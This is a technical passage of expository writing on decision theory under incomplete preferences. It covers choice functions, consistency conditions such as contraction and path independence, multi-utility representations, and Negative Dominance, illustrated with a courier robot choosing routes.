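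The theorem partly supports defenders of transitivity. If a Suzumura-consistent agent has a complete ranking, the ranking must be transitive. Given x ≽ y and y ≽ z, consistency rules out z ≻ x, so completeness implies x ≽ z. Bradley's requirement is therefore weaker than transitivity only for agents whose rankings are incomplete.

A completion can also yield a utility function. Gorno and Monteiro prove that, when the options can be listed, some function gives strictly preferred options higher numbers and equally good options the same number if and only if the ranking is Suzumura consistent. But maximising such a function can exclude choices that the agent's ranking permits. Any such function for the teacher must give Bob and Carol the same number and Ann a higher one. If only Ann and Carol were candidates, both would be maximal and strongly maximal, but maximising the function would select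 only Ann.

For transitive preferences like the courier's, Gorno and Monteiro show that a suitable function exists for each menu, provided the preferences have a function of this kind. Assigning 1 to A, B and C and 0 to A-minus puts exactly the maximal routes on top. But if the menu is only A-minus and B, both routes are maximal and this function still ranks B higher, so the robot would need a different function for that menu.

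Gorno and Monteiro see their result for intransitive rankings as mainly useful when an observer has recorded only some of an agent's comparisons. If the teacher hasn't yet compared Ann with Carol, the completion gives the answer she is committed to, but it attributes to her a preference she doesn't have if she has compared them and found no basis for a ranking.

### Picking one of the remaining options

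The courier still has to take one of A, B and C. Bradley observes that preferences can explain why an agent did not choose an option, but usually not why it chose one permitted option over another. Explaining that choice requires some further factor, such as which option was most noticeable or what convention required.

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing from "picking", which is selecting an option without a reason to prefer it, as when a shopper takes one of many identical cans of soup. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), researchers have explained a variety of human behaviour by supposing that people first narrow a menu to its maximal options and then apply a second criterion, often with some randomness.

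The simplest method for choosing between options the agent cannot compare is to pick arbitrarily. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, an article on artificial agents with preferential gaps, describes a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off, an observer can predict where it will end up, but going to the hay and going to the water were both permissible when it picked one.

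Randomising makes the robot's choices less regular, but the odds depend on how the designer counts options. If the courier gives each maximal route the same chance, it takes A one time in three. If the menu also includes the parallel street with the same scores as A, the courier takes a fast and risky route half the time, even though the added street offers no new trade-off.

With a second criterion, the robot's choices become predictable. If the criterion is the sum of speed and safety, the first stage is redundant, because a route with the highest sum is always maximal. An unrelated criterion can make the robot's choices between pairs form a cycle, even if neither its ranking nor the criterion contains one. Suppose the robot takes the shortest maximal route, and A-minus is 4 kilometres long, B is 5 and A is 6. It takes A-minus over B and B over A because they are shorter, but it takes A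 over A-minus because A is the only maximal route in that pair.

Some choices seem too important to settle by picking arbitrarily. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Tossing a coin seems unfitting here, though it would be fine for choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Wang argues that people can deliberate until they form a preference, even without learning new facts, whereas AI agents designed as optimisers can pick but lack the autonomy to revise their own objectives in this way.

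A designer can instead leave the decision to people, though a courier at a junction rarely has time for this. Wang describes a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. They identified the policies that no other policy could improve on in one respect, such as deaths or regional fairness, without doing worse in another, and let policymakers choose among them.

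### Is every maximal option permissible?

If maximality is sufficient for permissibility, the courier may take any of A, B and C. The argument for sufficiency is that an agent can't be faulted for passing up a better option if there wasn't one. The philosopher Martin Peterson defends a similar principle about value. He thinks that facts about which options are better capture everything there is to know about their value, and that value should guide choice. On this view, if no option is better than x, no other fact about value could make x impermissible.

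Carol is a counterexample if Bradley is right about her, but only for agents whose preferences are not transitive. Wang raises a different worry, which also applies to the courier. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-undominated, because each is better on some objective, yet the choice between them is not hard. Similarly, a route with speed 10 and safety 0 would be maximal under the courier's rule, since no other route is as fast. A defender of maximality can reply that the fault is in the ranking, because the designer surely prefers C to that route, and adding this preference would eliminate it. A designer who leaves out obvious preferences will therefore get maximal options that nobody would endorse.

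In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley attacks the principle with a puzzle from Brian Hedden. Box A holds tickets for a safari and box B holds tickets for a scuba-diving holiday. You cannot compare the two holidays, and adding $50 to either would not change that. On Monday you put $50 in one of the boxes, and on Tuesday you take a box. Suppose you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba tickets. Both boxes are maximal on Tuesday, because you do not prefer the safari with $50 to scuba diving without it. But you end up with only the scuba holiday, when you could have had it and the $50.

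Three claims therefore conflict: preferences can be incomplete, maximality is sufficient for permissibility, and taking the box without the money is impermissible. Seamus Bradley reads Peterson and Adam Elga as rejecting the first claim and Hedden as rejecting the third, and he rejects the second himself. He still holds that optimal options are permissible and non-maximal options are impermissible. For options that are maximal but not optimal, he thinks permissibility depends on a rational way of picking as well as on preferences. He proposes that by putting the money in a box, you commit yourself to picking that box on Tuesday.

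He also considers a stricter test, which requires an option to rank first in at least one completion the agent regards as admissible. This does not solve the puzzle, because scuba diving without the money ranks first on Tuesday for anyone who likes it enough. The test can also forbid sensible compromises. If the courier's admissible completions are the weighted averages of speed and safety, then under every weighting at least one of A and B scores 6 or more, while C scores 5, so C is never permissible.

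Elga objects to solutions that rely on past plans. Someone who came across the two boxes on Tuesday could take either, and it seems odd that a person with the same preferences and options should be less free because of what she did on Monday. Seamus Bradley replies that the past may be irrelevant to choosing, but it is relevant to picking, which is what you do when you prefer neither option. You have to pick one of the boxes somehow, and you give up nothing you prefer by taking the one with the money.

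## Choice functions and their consistency conditions

Given a ranking, maximality and strong maximality determine what an agent may choose. Choice theorists also work in reverse, asking whether any ranking could account for what an agent may choose from each menu. This approach suits a robot that has to learn what someone wants, because the robot can observe choices but not preferences. For this reason, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* uses a choice function to describe a person's decision problem.

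A choice function f assigns to every finite, non-empty menu S a non-empty subset f(S), the options the agent may choose. We call these options acceptable on S. Alva and Doğan (2021) note in *Choice and Market Design* that when f(S) contains several options, the agent may be indifferent among them, or f(S) may be an intermediate result that a later stage narrows down. The courier's coin toss to pick one of its maximal routes is an example of such a later stage.

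This definition doesn't constrain how an agent's choices from one menu relate to its choices from another. Three options already allow 189 choice functions, because each of the three pairs has three possible choices (one option, the other, or both) and the full menu has seven. Consistency conditions exclude odd patterns like the one Brandt and Harrenstein (2009) describe in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, in which someone chooses apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on learning that chocolate mousse is also available.

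### Five conditions

In this table, S ⊆ T means that every option on S is also on T, and S ∪ T is the menu of everything on S or T.

| Condition | Definition |
|---|---|
| Contraction (Sen's alpha) | If S ⊆ T, and x is on S and acceptable on T, then x is acceptable on S |
| Expansion (beta) | If S ⊆ T, x and y are both acceptable on S, and y is acceptable on T, then x is acceptable on T |
| Union (gamma) | If x is acceptable on S and on T, then x is acceptable on S ∪ T |
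| Aizerman | If f(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T, then f(S) ⊆ f(T) |
| Path independence | f(S ∪ T) = f(f(S) ∪ f(T)) |

Under contraction, an acceptable option stays acceptable when other options disappear. The dessert eater violates it, because brownies are acceptable when pie and mousse are available but not when pie is the only alternative. Contraction has several other names, including Chernoff's condition and independence of irrelevant alternatives. (Some authors also use "expansion" for gamma.)

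Expansion requires that if two options are both acceptable in a menu, any larger menu must leave both acceptable or neither. The courier violates it because A-minus and B are both acceptable when they are the only options, but adding A eliminates only A-minus. Bradley thinks that an agent with incomparable options should be free to violate expansion, since a new option can be better than one of them without being better than the other.

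Maximal choice always satisfies union, because if nothing in S beats x and nothing in T beats x, then nothing in S ∪ T does. Strong maximality can violate it. For example, when the teacher has one prize, Carol is an acceptable choice against Ann alone or Bob alone, but not when both are available.

The Aizerman condition requires that dropping rejected options never makes another rejected option acceptable. The teacher violates this too, because Carol becomes acceptable if Bob withdraws.

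The economist Charles Plott proposed path independence in 1973. An agent that satisfies it can split a menu into parts, choose from each part, then choose among the survivors, and end up with the same options as if it had considered the whole menu at once. The teacher violates path independence because she would choose only Ann from the full menu, but if she first compares Ann with Bob, only Ann survives, and comparing Ann with Carol then leaves both. An agent with intransitive preferences that uses strong maximality may therefore need to consider the whole menu, including options it has already ruled out.

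### Which rankings can explain the choices

The following results hold when there are finitely many options and every menu has at least one acceptable option. A linear order is a complete and transitive ranking without ties.

| Conditions that f satisfies | What f(S) then consists of | Number of the 189 choice functions |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction and union | The maximal options under an acyclic strict preference | 25 |
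| Contraction and Aizerman | The top option on S of each of several linear orders | 22 |
| Contraction, union and Aizerman | The maximal options under a transitive strict preference | 19 |
| Contraction and expansion | The optimal options under a complete and transitive ranking | 13 |

Each result also holds in reverse, so that, for example, optimal choice from a complete and transitive ranking always satisfies contraction and expansion.

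Kenneth Arrow proved the result about complete and transitive rankings in 1959, using the weak axiom of revealed preference, which is equivalent to contraction and expansion together. Let x ≽ y mean that x is acceptable on the menu of x and y. This relation is complete because every pair has an acceptable option. To show that it is transitive, suppose that x ≽ y and y ≽ z. If z is acceptable on the menu of all three, then by contraction it is acceptable on the menu of y and z. Since y is also acceptable on that menu, expansion makes y acceptable on the menu of three. By the same reasoning, if y is acceptable on the menu of three, so is x. Some option on that menu must be acceptable, so x is. By contraction, x is then acceptable on the menu of x and z, so x ≽ z. A similar argument shows that f(S) contains exactly the optimal options.

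A utility function can represent any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options. An agent therefore chooses as if it were maximising a single utility function if and only if its choices satisfy contraction and expansion. The courier's choices satisfy contraction but not expansion, so no utility function represents them.

Sen proved the result about contraction and union in 1971. Let x ≻ y, or "x beats y", mean that only x is acceptable on the menu of x and y. If x is acceptable on a larger menu, then by contraction it is acceptable against each rival separately, so nothing on that menu beats it. Conversely, if nothing on the menu beats x, then x is acceptable against each rival, and applying union repeatedly makes it acceptable on the whole menu. The relation ≻ has no cycles, because a menu whose options formed a cycle would have no acceptable option. This argument adds rivals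 one at a time, so it applies only to finite menus. The computer-checked version in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Choice_Functions* states this restriction explicitly.

*On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022) shows that union alone is equivalent to choosing the maximal elements of a ranking that can vary with the menu, provided that weak preferences on a small menu persist on every larger one.

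Contraction and the Aizerman condition are together equivalent to path independence. If an agent satisfies both, then by contraction, any option acceptable on S ∪ T is also acceptable on whichever part it came from, so it survives the first stage of a staged choice. The first stage therefore removes only options that the agent would reject anyway, and under the two conditions, removing them does not change which options are acceptable. Alva and Doğan also prove the converse, that path independence implies both conditions.

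### A choice rule that pairwise comparisons cannot reproduce

Suppose the designer replaces the courier's rule with one that keeps any route that is the fastest or the safest on the menu. Of A, B and C, A is the fastest, B is the safest and C is second in both speed and safety.

| Menu | Kept under the new rule | Maximal under the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | A and C | A and C |
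| B and C | B and C | B and C |
| A, B and C | A and B | A, B and C |

The new rule is path independent. The robot keeps every route from a menu of one or two, so if the full menu is split into smaller ones, the first stage removes nothing and the second stage leaves A and B. But the rule violates union, because C is acceptable when the only alternative is A or the only alternative is B, but not when both are available.

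No relation between pairs of routes could produce these choices by maximality. The robot may take C when the only alternative is A, and also when it is B, so neither A nor B beats C. Maximality would therefore allow C on the full menu, but the robot rejects it. This holds even if the relation is incomplete or intransitive. It also follows that someone who observed every acceptable choice from every pair of routes, but not from the full menu, could not tell the two rules apart.

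Whether the robot should drop C depends on what the scores are for. A designer who likes compromises should keep the old rule. But suppose the robot will learn, just before it leaves, whether the parcel is urgent, in which case only speed matters, or fragile, in which case only safety matters. C would not be the best route in either case, so the robot can discard it.

The new rule chooses the top route from each of two linear orders, which are A, C, B by speed and B, C, A by safety. Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski announced in 1981 that every path-independent choice function has this form, although it may need more than two orders. Conversely, any rule of this form is path independent. The top option on S ∪ T in a given order is also the top option on whichever of S and T contains it, so it survives the first stage and comes top again in the second.

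For the other direction, Alva and Doğan construct the orders from the choices. They list any acceptable option from the full menu, remove it, and repeat with what remains until nothing is left. For the robot, this can produce four orders: A, B, C; A, C, B; B, A, C; and B, C, A.

To check that the construction works, suppose x comes before everything else on S in one of these orders. When x was listed, it was acceptable on the remaining menu, which still contained all of S, so by contraction x is acceptable on S. Conversely, suppose x is acceptable on S. Starting from the full menu, keep listing and removing acceptable options that are not on S until every remaining acceptable option is on S. The remaining menu then differs from S only by rejected options, so x is acceptable on it and can be listed next, ahead of the rest of S.

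The orders by speed and safety are enough to reproduce the robot's choices, and so is the full set of four. An observer therefore cannot tell from the choices alone which orders the robot uses, or how many. Danilov (2021), in *Choice functions on posets*, extends the theorem to cases where the options themselves are partially ordered.

Alva and Doğan are interested in matching, for example between students and schools. Here f(S) is the group of applicants a school would admit together, rather than a shortlist from which it will pick one. The standard matching algorithm has students apply in rounds and relies on rejections being final. Path independence ensures this without requiring the school to rank all applicants on one list. For example, a school with three places might reserve one for students from poorer families and one for students from middle-income families, and give the third to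 the best remaining applicant. Path independence similarly lets a robot safely discard routes while it is still searching for others.

Path independence also matters when a robot picks at random from f(S). A plausible requirement is that adding a route to the menu never makes the robot more likely to take a route that was already there. *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) shows that, if the relative odds of any two acceptable options are fixed, this requirement can hold only if f is path independent. But path independence is not enough for every choice of odds. Suppose that under the new rule the robot is twice as likely to take C as A when both are acceptable, and equally likely to take A and B. It then takes A one time in three when the only alternative is C, but half the time when B is available too.

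### When the menu changes the choice

All four results in the table of theorems require contraction, but people sometimes have good reasons to violate it. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) discuss several examples in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. In one, from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner chooses fish over steak, then switches to steak when the waiter mentions that frogs' legs and fried snails are also available. The diner thinks only good restaurants serve snails, and trusts only a good restaurant to cook a steak properly.

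In another example, from Sen, a guest at a party is offered a tray with several pears and one apple. He likes apples better but takes a pear, because he thinks it rude to take the last fruit of its kind. If there had been a second apple, he would have taken an apple.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that the menu plays different roles in these cases. The diner learns from it about the quality of the steak, which would matter to him whatever else was on offer. The guest already knows everything about the apple, but his rule of politeness depends on what else is on the tray. A robot could have reasons of either kind. If a ferry appears among its routes, it might infer that the sea is calm and the coast road is safe today. A robot told to leave one charging bay free would use the nearest bay when two are free, but not when it is the only one.

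Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, give a further case, a two-player game in which a player chooses a from the strategies a, b and c, but chooses c if b is removed. When b is available, the opponent expects the player not to use c and responds in a way that makes a the best strategy. Without b, the opponent responds differently and c becomes best. The player pursues the highest payoff in both cases, so someone testing a robot that interacts with other agents should look for consistency in the outcomes it pursues rather than in the actions it takes.

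Sen argues from such examples in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that we cannot determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the agent's objectives, values or norms.

A common reply is that the examples describe the options badly. Brandt and Harrenstein consider a modest person who won't take the largest piece of cake, and suggest that she is really choosing between combinations of a piece for herself and the pieces left for others. In the same way, "the last apple" and "an apple when there is another" are different options, so the guest can find the first unacceptable and the second acceptable without violating contraction.

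But if options can be redescribed without limit, the conditions no longer exclude anything. Bhattacharyya and colleagues consider making the whole menu part of each option's description, so that the guest chooses "an apple from a tray with one apple and ten pears". Each option then appears on only one menu, so violating contraction is logically impossible. Even the dessert eater counts as consistent, because brownies from a menu with mousse are a different option from brownies from a menu without it.

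Bhattacharyya and colleagues' own, more limited proposal treats an option on two menus as different only when the menus differ in a respect relevant to the agent. The guest cares whether the fruit is the last of its kind, and the diner cares how likely the steak is to be good. They accept that this proposal doesn't answer Sen's argument, because an observer has to know something about the agent's motives to decide which differences are relevant.

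Another approach, from Bossert and Suzumura, is to remove the options that a norm forbids and then require consistent choices from the rest. This works for the polite guest, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people sometimes break norms when they have enough to gain. A guest who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last one. The approach seems better suited to a robot whose designer intends a norm to have no exceptions.

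Designers can use contraction to test a robot for faults because, unlike observers, they can decide in advance which features of a menu may affect its choice. Suppose the only such feature is whether a charging bay is the last one free. If the robot will use bay 1 when bays 1, 2 and 3 are free, but not when only bays 1 and 2 are free, it violates contraction. The designer can't excuse this by redescribing the bays, because bay 1 isn't the last one free in either case.

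### Selection functions

A designer can give the agent the context as a separate input instead of adding it to the description of each option. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) represents a situation by a function p: X → R, which maps each action in X to its outcome in R. A selection function takes the whole of p as its input and returns a set of acceptable actions, so its type is ε: (X → R) → P(X), where P(X) is the set of all subsets of X. Utility maximisation is the special case in which p gives each action's utility and ε returns the actions with the highest utility.

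A selection function can depend on how the agent would reach an outcome, as well as on which outcomes are possible. Hedges and colleagues describe an agent that likes three beaches equally, one reached by a single highway, one by two and one by three. The agent goes to the beach with three highways because a traffic jam is least likely to cut it off. If new roads gave a different beach the most highways, the agent would go there instead, although the possible outcomes would be the same. A choice function that received only the list of beaches could not represent this.

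The companion paper *A Higher-order Framework for Decision Problems and Games* (2018) considers rules that take p, the map from actions to outcomes, and return a set of good outcomes. Assuming there are at least as many actions as outcomes, such a rule depends only on which outcomes are attainable if and only if it works by applying a choice function to the set of attainable outcomes. Choice functions are therefore the special case in which it doesn't matter which action leads to which outcome.

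Selection functions give a different way to represent norms about actions. Consider an agent that wants money but acts dishonestly only if doing so would pay more than some threshold. An economist could model this agent by lowering the value of money obtained dishonestly, but Hedges and colleagues object that someone would have to work out the new values for each problem, and again whenever the norms changed. A selection function can encode the agent's rule directly and apply it to any situation. Programmers can write such functions in languages like Haskell and combine them when several agents interact.

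Selection functions don't impose any consistency conditions by themselves. *Higher-Order Decision Theory* gives the example of a person who always orders the second most expensive wine. If the wines cost £10, £20 and £30, this person orders the £20 bottle, but if the £30 bottle is sold out, they order the £10 bottle. This violates contraction, so a designer who wants a robot to satisfy that condition has to check the selection function it uses.

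## Several utility functions in place of one

The rule that keeps only the fastest and the safest route ignores everything below the top of the speed and safety rankings. A designer can instead use both rankings in full, and count one route as at least as good as another when it ranks at least as high in both. This is the courier's original rule. It is a simple case of a multi-utility representation, which is a set U of utility functions such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

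The courier's set contains two functions, speed and safety. If one function ranks option x above option y and another ranks y above x, the two options are incomparable. An option is maximal, or Pareto-undominated, if no other option on the menu is at least as good by every function and better by at least one.

### Every quasi-ordering has such a set

Every quasi-ordering has a multi-utility representation, however many pairs of options it leaves unranked. To build one, define for each option z a function u_z that assigns 1 to every option at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. Suppose x ≽ y. Whenever u_z(y) = 1, y is at least as good as z, so by transitivity x is too, and u_z(x) = 1. Every function therefore assigns x at least as high a value as y. Conversely, suppose every function assigns x at least as high a value as y. Since y ≽ y, u_y(y) = 1, so u_y(x) = 1 as well, which means that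 x ≽ y.

This construction produces four functions for the courier, one per route, although two functions, speed and safety, are enough to represent the same ranking. It also works for the lexicographic courier, whose complete ranking has no single utility function when safety can take any real value. It does not work for the teacher's intransitive ranking of Ann, Bob and Carol, because any relation with a multi-utility representation is transitive.

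A designer may want the functions to be continuous, so that tiny changes in a route do not cause large changes in its utilities, or may want only a few functions. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, find that a representation exists under surprisingly weak conditions, even when the functions must be continuous, but not when the set of functions must be finite. If a robot has finitely many options, its preferences can always be represented with a finite set, because the construction needs only one function for each option.

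### Sets of expected utilities

Over lotteries, the functions should do more than order the options. Each should value a lottery at its expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's single function does. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok showed in 2004 what remains of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem without completeness. Suppose an agent's preferences over lotteries are reflexive and transitive, and satisfy independence and continuity. Then there is a set U of utility functions on outcomes such that

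f ≽ g exactly when Σ f(o)u(o) ≥ Σ g(o)u(o) for every u in U,

where f(o) and g(o) are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome o. Conversely, any preferences of this form meet the conditions. Continuity here means that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the two limits.

With finitely many outcomes, a geometric argument shows why this is true. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) gives the argument in a more general setting, where the agent's beliefs can also be incomplete. We can write each lottery as a list of probabilities and subtract g from f. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery shrinks this difference but keeps its direction, so by independence only the direction matters. If two differences are favourable, independence and transitivity make their sum favourable. The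 favourable directions therefore form a convex cone, and by continuity the cone includes its boundary. Such a cone is the intersection of a collection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the differences d for which Σ d(o)u(o) ≥ 0, for some list of numbers u(o), which is a utility function.

The robot in the earlier example cannot name a break-even gamble for a slow, safe trip. Suppose the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0. If the gap in the robot's ranking runs from a 10 to a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome, two utility functions together represent its preferences, one giving the trip 0.1 and the other 0.9.

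McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, study a weaker continuity condition, on which y ≽ z whenever every mixture of y with some of x is better than z. They prove that this condition and independence are enough for a representation by several utility functions if there are countably many outcomes, but not in general if there are uncountably many. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) also covers preferences that are neither transitive nor continuous. Its representation uses several sets of utility functions, and x is at least as good as y if every function in at least one set gives x at least as much expected utility as y.

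A single utility function is unique up to its zero point and unit, but a set of utility functions can be changed in other ways and still represent the same preferences. Dubra and colleagues show that two sets represent the same preferences over lotteries when they generate the same closed convex cone, once constant functions are included. McCarthy and colleagues generalise this result. Adding the average of speed and safety to the courier robot's set doesn't change the preferences it represents, because any lottery that does at least as well on both scores also does at least as well on their average, so the preferences don't determine whether the average is one of the robot's utility functions.

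Replacing the two functions with two mixtures does change the preferences. Suppose one mixture puts nine tenths of the weight on speed and one tenth on safety, and the other does the reverse. Route A, with speed 9 and safety 3, now scores higher on both than a route with speed 3 and safety 3.5, so it is preferred. The original rule would leave the two routes unranked. A set of functions can therefore rank two options when one is much better in one respect and slightly worse in another, and still leave them unranked when the gain and loss are closer in size.

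### Unanimity, weighted sums and priorities

A designer who has several utility functions does not have to require unanimity. Two other common rules are to add the functions up with weights, which is the usual form of scalarisation, and to put them in order of priority. On the courier's scores they give these results:

| Rule | Ranking | Choice from all four routes |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | A above A-minus, nothing else | A, B or C |
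| Weighted sum, 0.6 on speed | A, A-minus, B, C | A |
| Speed first, then safety | A, A-minus, C, B | A |
| Safety first, then speed | B, C, A, A-minus | B |

Any fixed weight w on speed gives each route a single score, so any two routes can be compared and the ranking is complete. As before, A scores 3 + 6w, B scores 9 − 6w, and C scores 5 for every w. If both weights are positive, the highest-scoring route is always undominated.

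The converse fails. A wins when w is above 1/2, B wins when it is below, and they tie on 6 at exactly 1/2. C never wins, although nothing dominates it, so a designer who tried every weight to find every reasonable route would miss it. C loses because it lies below the line between A and B. A coin toss between A and B has an average speed of 6 and an average safety of 6, which is better than C's 5 and 5. On any finite menu, an option loses under every weighting if and only if some lottery over the menu has a higher average on every objective. A compromise route with speed 7 and safety 7 would lie above the line and would win for weights between 1/3 and 2/3.

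Other ways of combining the scores can select C. One is to rank routes by the lower of their two scores, which is 5 for C and 3 for both A and B. This may suit a designer who thinks a 3 on either scale is nearly a failure. The rule is still a single utility function and still produces a complete ranking.

A lexicographic rule, such as putting safety first, also gives a complete ranking, but it allows no trade-offs. If scores are whole numbers from 0 to 10, the sum 11 × safety + speed ranks routes whose scores are certain in the same order as putting safety first, because one point of safety outweighs any difference in speed.

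Under uncertainty, the weighted sum no longer imitates lexicographic priority. A robot that puts expected safety first will give up any amount of speed for a 1 per cent chance of one more point of safety, but the weighted sum values that chance at only 0.11 points of speed. With a larger weight, the same problem arises at smaller probabilities. No set of expected utilities can represent the priority either, because the priority violates continuity for lotteries as it does for sure routes. The robot prefers any chance of an extra point of safety, however small, to a point of speed, but without that chance it prefers the faster route. Lexicographic priority therefore suits goals that must never be traded for others, such as shutdown in some designs, but where almost every action slightly affects the first goal, the second will hardly ever affect the choice.

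A designer who needs a complete ranking can look for the one that changes the robot's choices least. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, measure the distance between two rankings by counting, for every possible menu, the options that are maximal under one ranking but not the other, and adding up the counts. They prove that the nearest complete ranking is always a completion of the original. For the courier's four routes, this ranking ranks A, B and C equally and A-minus last. It departs from the courier's rule by rejecting A-minus on the three menus that offer it with B, C or both but without A.

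However, Nishimura and Ok show that on a full grid of speed and safety scores, the nearest complete ranking orders options by the sum of the two scores. That gives some support to equal weights. But the sum ranks C below A, while the ranking for the four routes ties them, so how A and C compare depends on which other routes the designer includes.

### The case for finding the trade-off

Defenders of a single function can say that this is the wrong way to get one, and that the designer should ask the client what the trade-off is. Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in 1976, breaks this task into questions that people can answer. The designer first asks the client what probability p would make a gamble between a perfect route (with probability p) and a worthless one as good as the certainty of a route with speed 10 and safety 0. If utility is a weighted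 sum, and the perfect route has utility 1 and the worthless one 0, then p is the weight on speed.

The theory also gives a test for whether a weighted sum is appropriate. One coin toss yields either 9 on both scores or 3 on both. Another yields either A or B. Each gives an even chance of speed 9 or 3 and an even chance of safety 9 or 3, so a client whose utility is a weighted sum must be indifferent between the two tosses. If she isn't, the designer can add a term for the interaction between speed and safety.

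The scales can also be nonlinear. A client might say that going from 3 to 5 matters much more than going from 5 to 9, and value scores of 3, 5 and 9 at 0.2, 0.7 and 1. With equal weights, A and B are then worth 0.6 each and C is worth 0.7. On this view, C failed to win under any weighting only because the designer had measured the scores badly, and much apparent incomparability comes from asking too few questions. A robot with one function also makes the same trade-off on every trip, whereas a robot that picks arbitrarily may accept a risk on Monday that it gives something up to avoid on Tuesday.

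This is a good reason to ask the questions, but the method assumes that the client has a break-even chance to find. A client who has none may still name one to be polite. The study of the polluted beach suggests that a precise answer can depend a good deal on how the question is asked. If the client says 0.4 because she had to say something, the robot will choose B over A on her behalf for no reason she would recognise.

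A set of utility functions makes it possible to record only what she is sure of. Suppose utility is a weighted sum of the original scores, and she is confident that the weight on speed is between 0.4 and 0.55. The two functions with weights at the ends of this range are enough to represent it, because each route's score changes linearly with the weight. A and B both beat C and A-minus under both functions. A and B remain unranked against each other, as do A-minus and C. The questions have narrowed the menu to A and B without requiring the designer to make up an exact weight.

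### Negative dominance

Preferences represented by a set of expected utilities satisfy independence, and Lederman argues that an agent with such preferences must therefore have an odd preference. His axiom of Negative Dominance requires that an agent prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This is hard to dispute when preferences are complete. If no outcome of the first lottery is better than any outcome of the second, then every outcome of the second is at least as good as every outcome of the first, and the agent has no reason to prefer the first.

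The coin toss between A and B violates the axiom. The courier prefers neither A nor B to C, but both of its utility functions give the toss an expected value of 6 and C a value of 5. It must therefore prefer the toss to C, even though it will end up driving along A or B. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, gives a similar example. Mira, a collector, has five marbles and five matchsticks and cannot decide whether to give up two of either for four of the other. Offered both trades, she may take either one or keep what she has. But if she is offered only a coin toss between the trades, she must accept.

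One could blame the averaging, since it discards information. The toss between A and B has the same average as a toss between a route with 9 on both scores and one with 3 on both, but only in the second toss is one result plainly better than C. The trouble is that much weaker premises lead to the same place:

1. If only one score varies in a lottery, the robot is indifferent between the lottery and its average.
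2. Independence holds.
3. A route with a higher score on one objective and no lower score on the other is better.
4. The robot prefers neither A nor B to C.

In the derivation, each pair of numbers gives speed and then safety, and all the routes in a lottery are equally likely.

| Lottery | Compared with C | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 5) or (1, 5) | Equally good | Only speed varies, and it averages 5 |
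| (5, 9) or (5, 1) | Equally good | Only safety varies, and it averages 5 |
| (9, 5), (1, 5), (5, 9) or (5, 1) | Equally good | Independence |
| (9, 5), (1, 9), (5, 9) or (9, 1) | Better | Two of the routes have improved on one score |
| (9, 3) or (3, 9), which are A and B | Better | (9, 5) and (9, 1) average to A, (1, 9) and (5, 9) to B |

In the last step, the first premise lets us replace each pair with its average, and independence lets us put the averages into the larger lottery. The robot must then prefer the toss to C, so the premises are inconsistent with Negative Dominance. The result doesn't depend on which side of the coin leads to which route, unlike in the philosopher Caspar Hare's puzzle of opaque sweetening.

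Weakening the first premise slightly does not remove the conflict. Lederman still derives a conflict if the robot is averse to risk or cares less about each extra point of speed, provided that each gamble on a single score is exactly as good as some sure score between its best and worst results. He also derives one if the robot accepts some trades between speed and safety, as long as others remain open.

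A set of utility functions can avoid the conflict by giving up the first premise altogether. Suppose the designer includes every function that never falls when a score rises. One of these gives 1 to any route with at least 5 on both scores and 0 to the rest, so it ranks C above the coin toss. The robot then has no preference between C and the toss. But with safety held fixed, the robot also cannot rank an even chance of speed 9 or speed 1 against any sure speed in between. Since every trip involves some risk, the robot would often be unable to rank its options.

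### Which premise to give up

Keeping independence and rejecting Negative Dominance preserves the theory of expected utilities, but its defender has to explain why a coin toss between A and B can be better than C when neither A nor B is. The best explanation treats incomparability as vagueness about the right weights. Whatever the weight on speed, A or B scores at least 6, so something in the toss is better than C, though it is indeterminate which. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) propose a weaker axiom based on this idea: one lottery is better than another only if, on every admissible way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The toss passes this test if the admissible completions are the weighted sums, but not if the designer also admits ranking by the lower score, which puts C above both A and B. The appeal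 to vagueness is also unavailable to someone who, like Raz, thinks there is no ranking to be vague about.

A different defence comes from Isaac Levi's theory, which allows an option only if it ranks highest under at least one of the agent's functions. If those functions are the weighted sums, C is not allowed when A and B are both available, so it is unsurprising that a toss between A and B beats C. Lederman finds this implausible because C is allowed against A alone and against B alone. Levi's theory then violates the union condition in the same way as the fastest-or-safest rule.

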